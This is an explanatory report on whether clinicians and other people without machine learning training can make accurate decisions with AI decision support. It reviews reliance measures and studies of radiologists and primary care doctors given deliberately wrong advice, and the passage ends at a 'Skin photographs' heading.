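# Does domain experience let people without machine learning expertise make accurate decisions with machine learning decision support?

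## What does the claim say, and how is it tested?

A decision support system is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person, who then makes the final decision. The systems considered here all use machine learning, so they derive their predictions from patterns in past data. Medicine, criminal justice, finance and hiring all use them. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of over 100 papers, gives the usual reason for leaving a person free to follow or ignore the prediction, which is that a mistake in these fields can do serious harm. Many of these people know their own field well but have never learned how such models work. According to one view, they can still make accurate decisions because their knowledge of the field lets them catch the model's errors.

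Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, with 14 years' experience, was listening to an ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Protocol called for immediate intravenous fluids. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so fluid given quickly could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told Hart to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), a physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) reports that the patient got a slow infusion of fluids instead.

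Neither account makes clear whether the woman had sepsis. The flag may have been right, in which case Hart corrected the treatment decision rather than the prediction. The case shows how experience could help, but not how often it does, because a nurse who wrongly withheld fluids would be unlikely to tell a magazine about it.

Hart was the reviewer in this case, the person who sees the system's advice and decides whether to follow it. A non-ML expert is a reviewer without training in how machine learning models are built or evaluated, whatever else they know. Domain experience is time spent on the kind of task the system advises on, usually measured in years, cases or career grade. Domain expertise is measured skill at that task without the system. Experience often brings expertise but does not guarantee it. ML knowledge is an understanding of how models are trained, how they are tested and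 how they are known to fail.

A person can have domain experience without machine learning expertise, or the reverse. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) recorded participants' experience of Cambridge, Massachusetts, separately from their experience with machine learning. Participants estimated apartment rents in the city, saw a model's prediction, and could then revise their estimates. Those who knew the city revised less, but their first estimates had also been closer to the model's, so a small revision need not mean that they distrusted the model.

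### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that, with the same system and the same cases, reviewers with more domain experience make more accurate final decisions than reviewers with less. Good comparisons would refute it if they found no difference in accuracy, or found that the more experienced reviewers were less accurate.

A stronger version of the claim is that people without domain experience cannot decide accurately with the system, whatever other knowledge or help they have. A single group of newcomers would refute this if ML knowledge, a short course or an explanation made them as accurate as experienced reviewers. An explanation here is information shown with a prediction to show why the model made it, such as a heat map or similar past cases.

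The version of the claim that matters most to anyone staffing a hospital ward or a benefits office is that experience is sufficient, meaning that experienced people will make accurate decisions with the system without being taught anything about machine learning. This version is false if experienced people regularly make wrong decisions because of the system's advice, or regularly reject advice that would have corrected them. Occasional mistakes of either kind don't refute it.

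The same evidence can support one version of the claim and contradict another. If experienced reviewers missed four in ten of a model's errors, beginners missed six in ten, and the two groups otherwise performed alike, then experience would help but would not be enough to make decisions accurate.

Current practice comes close to assuming that domain experience is sufficient. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that overseers are typically domain experts, who have the background to judge a system's output, or people trained to detect AI failures. But it lists knowledge as only one of four things an overseer needs, along with the power to intervene, self-control and the motivation to do the job properly. Hart had the knowledge, but a physician had to change the order.

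### Four outcomes and a formula

In a yes-or-no decision, the advice is right or wrong, and the reviewer follows or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. The invented numbers below are for a model that is right in 80 of 100 cases.

| | Reviewer follows | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (80 cases) | 68 correct decisions | 12 mistakes: underreliance |
| Advice wrong (20 cases) | 10 mistakes: overreliance | 10 correct decisions |

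Overreliance is following the system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Some researchers define overreliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where the reviewer was right at first and then switched to the wrong advice. It leaves out cases where the reviewer and the model already agreed, because nobody can tell whether the reviewer relied on the model. For example, two doctors can accept the same wrong diagnosis, one persuaded by the system and the other having already made the same mistake alone.

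Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, is a main cause of overreliance. Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even where it would improve decisions, is a main cause of underreliance. People do not consistently show either tendency. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites experiments in which people used advice from a model more than advice from a person, and others in which they used it less.

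Final accuracy follows from three quantities. Let a be the model's accuracy, R the reviewer's accuracy when the advice is right, and C the reviewer's accuracy when it is wrong. Then

final accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × C

In the table, a is 0.80, R is 68/80 or 0.85, and C is 10/20 or 0.50. Final accuracy is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.78. This reviewer catches half of the model's errors and still does slightly worse than the model alone, because the 12 good predictions thrown away outnumber the 10 bad ones caught. In general a reviewer improves on the model only when (1 − a) × C is larger than a × (1 − R), that is, when errors caught outnumber errors introduced. The more accurate the model, the harder this gets. (Where there are more than two options, as in most diagnosis, a reviewer can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one, so C has to count correct final decisions and not mere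 rejections.)

We can learn little about the accuracy of people's decisions from how often they follow the advice alone. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which a model is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds of cases. Their accuracy is 100% if they reject only the wrong advice, but 33.3% if they reject only correct advice.

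### Telling good advice from bad

A second invented reviewer, more sceptical than the one in the table, rejects 14 of the 20 wrong predictions but follows only 56 of the 80 right ones. The sceptic catches more of the model's errors than the first reviewer, 14 against 10, but has lower final accuracy, 70% against 78%.

What separates the two is inclination. Discrimination is a reviewer's ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, as distinct from a general inclination to follow or reject it. Someone who rejects everything resists all wrong advice and has no discrimination whatever. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treated oversight as a signal detection problem, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, built on that work. In signal detection theory, discrimination (written d′) compares how often a person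 follows right advice with how often they follow wrong advice:

d′ = z(R) − z(1 − C)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, and when there are two options, 1 − C is the rate of following wrong advice. Both invented reviewers score about 1.0, so they are equally good at spotting errors, but the sceptic is less willing to follow any advice.

Real data show the same trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a model that was right 75% of the time. All had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers. People who saw only the model's overall verdict followed right advice 67.8% of the time and rejected wrong advice 43.8% of the time, and their final accuracy was 61.8%. A richer display, with separate verdicts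 from the photographs and the specifications plus written explanations, raised final accuracy to 66.9% but lowered rejection of wrong advice to 35.4%. People had mostly become more willing to agree with the model, which raises accuracy when the model is usually right. Neither group reached the 75% they would have scored by accepting every verdict.

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, found a similar pattern between individuals when reanalysing an experiment in which 244 non-experts made judgements about art. Those who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). A study that reported only their performance on wrong advice would have ranked many of them in the wrong order. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) accordingly recommends reporting responses to correct and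 incorrect advice separately. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 medical studies and found that only 13 did so.

There is a further complication, and it matters a good deal for the claim about experience. A reviewer can do well on wrong advice simply by being good at the task. Berger and colleagues assume that people keep their answer whenever the model agrees with it, and that people and model err independently. Write h for the reviewer's accuracy alone, t for how often they adopt right advice that contradicts them, and k for how often they stand by a right answer against wrong advice. Their model then gives

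R = h + (1 − h) × t

C = h × k

Across ten datasets and over 41,000 judgements, people who were initially wrong switched to the model's correct answer about 34% of the time (t), and people who were initially right kept their answer when the model was wrong about 80% of the time (k). If those rates stay fixed and initial accuracy (h) rises from 0.70 to 0.85, as it might with years of practice, accuracy after seeing the model's answer rises from 0.80 to 0.90 when the model is right (R) and from 0.56 to 0.68 when it is wrong (C). With a model that is right 80% of the time, final accuracy rises from about 75% to 86%, although the reviewer handles disagreement with the model exactly as before.

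In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted them into thirds by unaided accuracy. The top third also did best with advice, but high and low performers did not differ systematically in how well they told right advice from wrong or in how inclined they were to follow it. This grouping was based on measured skill rather than years of experience, and some of the datasets used laypeople. Still, the result suggests that domain expertise can raise final accuracy without making people better at judging advice. Reviewers who would get a case wrong alone can get it right only by adopting right advice, which they may do because they are better at telling right advice from wrong or simply because they are more willing to follow advice.

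### The usual experiment

To measure these quantities, researchers need cases with known answers and advice that is wrong in a known share of them. They often introduce the errors deliberately. In 12 of the 45 medical studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, the researchers wrote the advice themselves, without a working model. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that in 20 of 22 studies that measured whether people relied on advice appropriately, participants judged each case alone, saw the advice, and then gave a final decision. To study experience, researchers compare groups that differ in years of experience or career grade.

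One experiment that Liu reanalysed shows why it is useful to record a judgement before participants see any advice. Its 223 participants, who had an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, made 24 judgements each, five of them with misleading advice. On those five, their accuracy was 51.0% before they saw the advice and 43.9% afterwards. The advice therefore lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points, and most of the final errors can't be attributed to it.

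In one variant of the test, the model's advice gets worse partway through. In a chess experiment with 100 participants, also among Liu's datasets, one group received advice that was right 80% of the time for 20 trials, then 20% of the time for the last ten. The share of good final moves fell from about 70% to 21%, then rose to 33% as players began to adapt.

The design allows three comparisons:

- With the person alone, which shows whether the system improves the reviewer's decisions. Berger and colleagues found that it did at every level of skill, but a reviewer can gain simply by deferring to a better model.
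- With the model alone, which shows whether the reviewer adds anything. The used-car buyers failed this test.
- With less experienced people, which is the only one of the three that bears directly on whether experience helps.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a more demanding benchmark, the highest accuracy achievable by combining the information in the person's first judgement and the model's advice. The meaning of "accurately" depends on which benchmark a study uses, and experienced reviewers can meet one without meeting another.

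Much of this research provides little evidence about professionals. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers. Nobody has domain experience in some of the tasks that Lai and colleagues list, such as recommending medicines for aliens. The medical studies recruited clinicians, but only two of the 45 took place in real clinical environments. Asking participants for a judgement before showing them the advice also differs from practice in some workplaces; Hart, for example, heard about the flag before examining the patient.

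The main limitation is that researchers can't randomly assign people to twenty years of practice. Senior doctors also differ from residents in age, specialty, having stayed in the job and, often, confidence. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which experts tended to rely too little on advice and novices too much, and attributes this pattern mainly to how competent people feel. If so, a gap between senior doctors and residents may reflect confidence as much as knowledge.

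Researchers can randomise the advice, so an experiment can establish that wrong advice makes experienced reviewers less accurate. This directly tests whether experience is sufficient for accurate decisions, and it doesn't require a group of beginners. It is harder to establish whether experience helps, because the evidence always compares different people. Giving experienced reviewers and beginners the same cases and measuring their accuracy without the system makes the comparison fairer, but researchers still can't randomly assign experience.

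## How can a person who does not know machine learning tell that a model is wrong?

A reviewer who can't inspect a model can still compare its prediction with what they know. Domain experience could help them judge the case themselves, know facts the model never received, sense when a case or an input is odd, understand how the data came to be recorded, or recognise which reasons make sense in the field.

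### A conflicting judgement

The simplest check is to answer the question yourself and compare your answer with the model's. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which people thought aloud while they guessed, with a model's help, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One participant saw a truck driver's profile, recalled that drivers who haul private goods earn good money for hard work, and said they would ignore the model's prediction.

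How much weight a reviewer should give to a disagreement with a model depends on how often each is wrong. Suppose that in a yes-or-no task the model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, the reviewer working alone is wrong in 30, and their errors are independent. The reviewer is right in 7 of the model's 10 errors and wrong in 27 of the 90 cases the model gets right, so they disagree in 34 cases, and the model is wrong in 7 of them. Disagreement therefore roughly doubles the chance that the model is wrong, from 10% to about 21%, but a reviewer who overruled the model only because they disagreed would be mistaken about four times in five.

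A reviewer who is wrong in only 10 cases disagrees with the model in 18, and the model is wrong in half of them. With a for the model's accuracy and h for the reviewer's accuracy alone, as before, the share of disagreements in which the model is wrong is

(1 − a) × h / [(1 − a) × h + a × (1 − h)]

This is above one half only when h is larger than a. For a reviewer less accurate than the model, disagreeing with the model is a reason to look again, but overruling it takes further evidence.

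Assuming that people and models err independently is optimistic, because a blurred scan or an unusual form of a disease can mislead both. The table also includes two hypothetical reviewers who have the same error rates but share more of the model's errors.

| Reviewer wrong in | Model's 10 errors that the reviewer shares | Disagreements per 100 cases | Model wrong in these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cases, independent errors | 3 | 34 | 7 (21%) |
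| 30 cases, overlapping errors | 6 | 28 | 4 (14%) |
| 10 cases, independent errors | 1 | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| 10 cases, overlapping errors | 5 | 10 | 5 (50%) |

For the weaker reviewer, overlap makes a disagreement a less reliable sign of a model error. For the stronger reviewer, a disagreement is as reliable a sign as before, but disagreements now expose only 5 of the model's errors instead of 9. In the other 5, the reviewer and the model agree on the wrong answer, so nothing prompts the reviewer to check again.

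The measured overlap between people's errors and a model's varies. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared panels of three people with a model on questions about topics such as bias and deceptive alignment. The panels were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%. The correlation between their errors was 0.41, close to the 0.44 in the bottom row of the table. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78–79%, or about 87% if the errors had been independent.

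The evidence from mammograms is more hopeful, because AI and human readers seem to make different mistakes. Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, gave 30 cases to 35 readers and an AI model. The model did poorly on seven cases and most readers were wrong on six. Only one case was in both groups, which is roughly what we would expect if the errors were independent, but 30 cases are very few. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* found that the cancers AI missed were smaller, with a median size of 9 mm, against 21 mm for those that human readers missed. But the researchers had picked cases where AI and readers disagreed, so the study can't show how often both miss the same cancer.

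Overlap between a person's errors and a model's is a particular problem for people who don't know how good the model is, including many without machine learning expertise. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) worked out when such a person can be sure of gaining from a model's predictions. If the model tracks the truth at least somewhat and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's, a cautious rule for combining the two is guaranteed to improve on the person's judgement alone. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the model is good enough and the person's judgement poor enough. In forecasting and social science data, they found positive correlations between the errors of people and language models. Prompting the models to consider what others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably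 remove it.

This assumes that reviewers form their judgement before they see the advice, because a judgement already influenced by the advice is a poor check on it. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammograms, found that radiologists' average errors matched the AI's in six of the seven places where its suggestion was wrong.

### Other grounds for doubt

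A reviewer who is no better than the model at the task can sometimes tell that a prediction is wrong, because the reviewer has information that the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula based on a professor's age, academic field and introversion puts the chance that he will go to the cinema tonight at 90%. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone would then reject the prediction, however good the formula's record, because the formula didn't include the injury.

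Facts as decisive as a broken leg are rare, and most of the extra facts a professional has are much weaker evidence. Meehl also reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. Kahneman and Klein (2009) point out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the formulas predicted better in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. A reviewer who overrules the model whenever they know an extra fact will reject many correct predictions.

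An experienced reviewer can also recognize an unusual case or a faulty input. Anyone looking at the patient can see that a weight in pounds was entered as kilograms. Recognizing unusual cases takes more skill, and Kahneman and Klein count it as a mark of real expertise. They describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who detected life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. A few of the nurses' cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. If a hospital monitored newborns with a warning system built from adult records, those nurses would have good reason to distrust it.

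However, a case that looks ordinary to a person can be unlike anything in a model's training data. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues tested five systems that classify skin lesions as melanoma or harmless. The developers of one, ModelDerm, had trained it only on ordinary photographs. On images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that dermatologists use routinely, it performed worst of the five and treated darker pigment as a sign that a lesion was harmless, the reverse of the medical view. Some of the other systems had an advantage because their training images overlapped with the test images. A dermatologist would see nothing unusual in such an image and would need to know what images the developers had used for training to suspect a problem.

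Knowing how people record data can also give someone reason to doubt a model. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. A model trained on that ward's records would have learned that his hunches predict typhoid, and a colleague who had followed him on his rounds could have explained why. Hospital data contain milder distortions of the same kind. Clinicians learn on the job, without studying machine learning, that doctors mostly biopsy lesions that worry them. A collection of biopsy-confirmed images therefore probably contains a larger share of difficult lesions than clinicians usually see.

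Finally, a reviewer who sees the reason for a prediction may find that it makes no sense in their field. Scanoma, a phone app that DeGrave and colleagues tested, labelled a harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves. A dermatologist shown that reason could give the prediction less weight. But the reason for a wrong prediction can also seem sensible to an expert. Scanoma labelled another harmless lesion as melanoma because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the research team said they would have biopsied that lesion too.

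Correct predictions can also look absurd. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) describes a 1977 demonstration by Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories. His chess program defended with a king and rook against a king and queen, using a precomputed table of moves for every possible position. International Masters who played the stronger side could not win, even after many attempts. They found the program's moves bizarre, especially when it separated its king from its rook. If they had been reviewing the moves for plausibility, they would have rejected good ones.

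### What knowledge of machine learning adds

Knowing machine learning mostly helps a reviewer anticipate the ways models fail. Models often do worse on populations or equipment that differ from those in their training data. They can rely on spurious cues, which are features that accompany the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. They can also be poorly calibrated, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right much less than 90% of the time. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, a review of barriers to medical AI, says that nobody can be certain how a model will behave on images from a new device, so the developers must test it and perhaps retrain it.

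These expectations seldom show whether a particular prediction is wrong. If a model's error rate doubles from 10% to 20% when it is used at a new hospital, four in five of its predictions there are still right, and knowing about the change doesn't show which ones are wrong. A reviewer can follow the advice less often, but that doesn't make them better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. For that, they need to see something in the case itself that is associated with the model's errors, such as a tint in a photograph that is known to mislead the model. Recognising such a sign takes some knowledge of the model as well as a look at the case.

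### The argument for substitution

The view that domain experience can substitute for ML knowledge rests on an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. People with long experience of a field judge its cases accurately.
2. When a model is wrong, such people will usually have grounds to notice.
3. Having noticed, they will reject the prediction and decide correctly.
4. None of this requires ML knowledge.
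5. So experienced people can make accurate decisions with a model they don't understand.

Step 1 is true in some fields and false in others. Kahneman, who had long documented errors of intuition, and Klein, who studied its successes in people such as fire commanders, set out to find where they disagreed. They ended up agreeing on two conditions for trustworthy professional intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. They cite a review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors, and poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others.

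These conditions imply that the argument should fail where feedback is late or missing, because people can then work for twenty years and become more confident without becoming more skilled. An employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have done. A judge who releases a defendant may hear of a new offence much later or not at all. In Australia, where women are invited for breast screening every two years, a radiologist who misses a small cancer may have no way of knowing until long afterwards.

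A model also has an advantage where cues are weak, because it uses them consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which mechanical prediction did better than clinicians in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. In fields like these, h is likely to be below a, and the reviewer will be wrong in most disagreements with the model.

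The argument seems to hold better for skin lesions. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes a study in which Julien Anriot and colleagues tested 652 physicians and several AI models on 1,117 cases. According to ReachMD's *Limits of AI for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Real-World Settings* (2026), dermatologists with more than ten years' experience beat every model, those with three to ten years matched the best model, and those with less than three did worse. Experience made less difference on the mammograms that Lewis and colleagues used. Radiologists with up to ten years' experience found more of the cancers than trainees (72% against 53%), but no other comparison by career stage showed a significant difference.

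Overlapping errors weaken step 2, since an expert who makes the same mistake as the model won't notice it. Kahneman and Klein argue that experts can be good at seeing that a situation breaks a familiar pattern, but that people, including experts, are poor at telling which of their own intuitions are sound. A reviewer's feeling of certainty that the model is wrong is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

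The think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues bears on step 3. Its 26 participants either judged incomes or guessed people's professions from their online biographies. Each judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again with a prediction and an explanation. The predictions were wrong in six of the 16. Chen and colleagues identified three routes by which people came to override the model:

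- They had a strong view of the answer, like the participant who knew about truck drivers.
- They knew something about the features in the explanation, and it discredited the prediction.
- They saw signs that the model was unreliable, either on this case or in general.

Participants often failed to take any of these routes even when their first judgement was right. With the half of the explanations that showed how much each feature or word had contributed to the prediction, people who had been right alone stayed right against wrong advice on only 13 of 31 occasions across the two tasks. A correct first judgement still helped a great deal, since people who had been wrong alone overcame wrong advice on just 3 of 47 occasions. When people gave up a correct income judgement, they usually said that their own view was weak and deferred to the model. In four of the ten cases where people gave up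 a correct judgement in the biography task, they disagreed with the explanation but followed the prediction anyway.

The other explanations showed the two most similar past cases, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. With these, people who had judged correctly kept their answer despite wrong advice 24 times out of 38. They did so 13 times out of 15 when the model had been wrong about both similar cases, so seeing those errors seems to have warned them that the advice might be wrong. Overall, people shown similar cases were about 71% accurate in both tasks, compared with about 60% for people alone and 62.5% for the model.

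These numbers are small, and the participants were poorly suited to testing the claim about experience. Neither task needed professional knowledge, and 42% of the participants considered themselves experts in machine learning or AI tools. Those who raised general limitations of AI, such as gender bias or trouble with rare kinds of case, mainly had machine learning experience. Many participants also didn't recognise the cases the second time, so some of the changed answers may reflect inconsistency. The study does show that a person can have the right answer, or see that the model's reason is a bad one, and still go along with the prediction.

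Step 4 is hardest to defend when the error comes from a spurious cue. DeGrave and colleagues studied what their five skin classifiers relied on. For the medical part of the work, two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, compared pairs of images of the same lesion that had been altered so that the classifier called one harmless and the other malignant. Without knowing which was which, they recorded every difference they could see, over hundreds of pairs for each classifier.

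The difference they noted most often was darker pigment, which dermatologists also use. But they found that hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint across the whole image could also affect the classifiers' predictions. To check the finding about tint, the team shifted the colours of 20,260 images. When images were pinker, one classifier labelled more of them harmless and another labelled more of them malignant. The team concluded that changes in lighting or camera settings could affect how well the classifiers perform in practice.

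The dermatologists could name these cues and say which were relevant to diagnosis, though this was not always clear-cut, because hair can indicate where on the body a lesion is, and skin texture can reflect age or sun exposure. But they could see what the classifiers were responding to only because machine learning researchers had made it visible. A dermatologist in a clinic who sees only the word "malignant" can't tell what the classifier responded to. To show this, the researchers extracted two of the classifiers from phone apps, rebuilt the systems in common software and improved an existing method for altering images. They then trained ten generative models, one for each classifier and type of image, which took between a week and a month each.

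ML knowledge therefore seems least necessary when the reviewer can see evidence against a prediction, such as a broken leg or a mistyped weight, and most necessary when the model has learned something wrong. Anriot and colleagues found that the most experienced dermatologists in their study outperformed every model, but still recommended teaching doctors how AI works and what its limitations are (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

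## Are experienced clinicians misled less by wrong advice on medical images?

Since 2021, four research teams have given chest X-rays, mammograms, eardrum photographs or skin photographs to people with different amounts of experience or training, along with advice that was sometimes wrong. The more experienced groups generally did better when the advice was wrong. It is less clear whether they resisted the advice or were just better at reading the images.

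### Earlier trials on X-rays and mammograms

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (*Do as AI say*, 2021) gave eight chest X-rays with short patient histories to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. These physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Each X-ray came with findings and a diagnosis, which were right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The label did not significantly affect the accuracy of the final diagnoses.

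Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice and 28% accepted both. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% accepted both. So radiologists rejected about 50% of the wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38%. Both figures overstate the participants' accuracy, because anyone who rejected a wrong diagnosis was credited with a correct one, even if the diagnosis they gave instead was also wrong.

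Radiologists were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more sceptical. Their accuracy was 40 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians' was 38 points higher, so the radiologists must have accepted about 90% of the right advice and the others about 75%. That gives a discrimination score (d′) of about 1.3 for the radiologists and 0.4 for the other physicians. Judged only by these accuracy gaps, wrong advice would seem to have affected both groups equally.

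Gaube and colleagues call physicians who accepted both pieces of wrong advice "susceptible", and found some even among those with good overall scores. But each physician received wrong advice on only two cases, so luck could produce much of this pattern. If every radiologist had an even chance of rejecting each piece of wrong advice, a quarter would accept both and a quarter would reject both, which is close to what happened. The results therefore give little reason to think that some radiologists are consistently more gullible than others.

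The study also compared specialties more than levels of experience. The radiologists had practised for about seven years on average, the emergency physicians for six and the internal medicine physicians for four, and most participants were under 35. Among radiologists, those with more years of practice tended to diagnose more accurately overall. But nothing the researchers measured, including years of practice, predicted who would accept wrong advice.

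The harm from wrong advice also depended on the case. Physicians were much less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice on two X-rays that tested known blind spots, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. Knowing to check those places is the kind of field knowledge that should let a reviewer catch an error, but many physicians still missed the errors.

Two years later, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues compared radiologists with one another in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all right, which may have encouraged trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

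| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still misread more than half of those mammograms. The moderately experienced radiologists were correct only five percentage points more often than the inexperienced ones. Over all 40 mammograms, these rates work out at about 62% correct for the inexperienced group, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%, so only the very experienced group did better, and only slightly.

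The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America. Thomas Dratsch, the study's lead author, had expected wrong suggestions to sway radiologists, especially less experienced ones, but was surprised that they also made highly experienced radiologists perform worse.

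Inexperienced radiologists were particularly likely to follow suggestions that put a mammogram in too high a category. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In a clinic, such errors could lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women.

Twenty-seven radiologists is a small sample to divide into three groups. The table also compares each group's results on different mammograms, not on the same mammograms with and without a suggestion. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, radiologists would have misread some of them even without advice. Very experienced radiologists might also have done better than the others on those 12 without advice, in which case resisting wrong suggestions would not explain all of their 26-point lead over the inexperienced group.

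### Eardrum photographs

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, first had 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden diagnose photographs of eardrums without advice, which helps to separate skill from resistance to advice. Participants viewed 21 photographs for 30 seconds each and classified each one as a normal eardrum, an acute middle-ear infection, or fluid behind the eardrum without an acute infection.

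They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities presented as an AI system's output. The participants didn't know that one of the researchers had made up these probabilities so that they favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

Every group was more accurate with the advice over all 21 photographs. Doctors with at least 11 years' clinical experience went from 69% to 80% correct, those with five years or less from 61% to 73%, and students from 64% to 74%. On the three photographs where the advice was wrong, every group was less accurate with it.

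| Group | Correct alone | Correct after wrong advice | Share of right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students (73) | 35% | 17% | 58% |
| Up to 5 years (78) | 40% | 24% | 55% |
| 6–10 years (74) | 42% | 27% | 52% |
| 11 years or more (34) | 56% | 36% | 47% |

The last column comes from a ratio that Hedman and colleagues call automation bias, which is the number of right answers people gave up after wrong advice divided by the number they kept. The ratio was 0.9 for the most experienced doctors. Because this is below one, the researchers write that these doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions".

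Their own results contradict this. A ratio of 0.9 means the most experienced doctors gave up almost as many right answers as they kept, and their accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, at least as much as in any other group. Not every change was due to the advice, since people don't always give the same answer twice. But participants changed a right answer 54% of the time when the advice contradicted it, compared with 9% when the advice agreed with it.

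Wrong advice reduced the most experienced doctors' accuracy by the most percentage points, but they also started with the highest accuracy. As a share of its starting level, accuracy fell by a little over a third for both these doctors and those with six to ten years' experience, and by about half for the students.

The most experienced doctors were 21 percentage points more accurate than the students before the wrong advice and 19 points more accurate after it. If they had abandoned right answers as often as the students did, they would have ended at about 30% correct instead of 36%. Keeping their right answers therefore accounts for roughly six points of their final lead, and most of the rest comes from having read the photographs better before the advice. Berger and colleagues found much the same when they grouped people by their skill without advice.

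Even those six points are uncertain, because they depend on only three photographs. The experienced doctors had given about 57 right answers in total on these photographs, and the students about 77. With so few answers, chance could easily explain why one group gave up 47% of its right answers and the other 58%.

The three photographs were also unusually hard. Participants working alone got 41% of them right, compared with 67% of the others. Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that this made the wrong advice harder to detect, so its effect might be smaller on easier photographs. The researchers also measured experience as years of clinical work of any kind, which is a rough guide to how many eardrums a doctor has examined.

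The participants seem to have been largely unaware that the advice was misleading them. For the three photographs with wrong advice, their accuracy dropped from 41% to 25% after they saw the advice, but their average confidence in their answers, rated from 1 to 6, stayed at 3.2.

### Skin photographs

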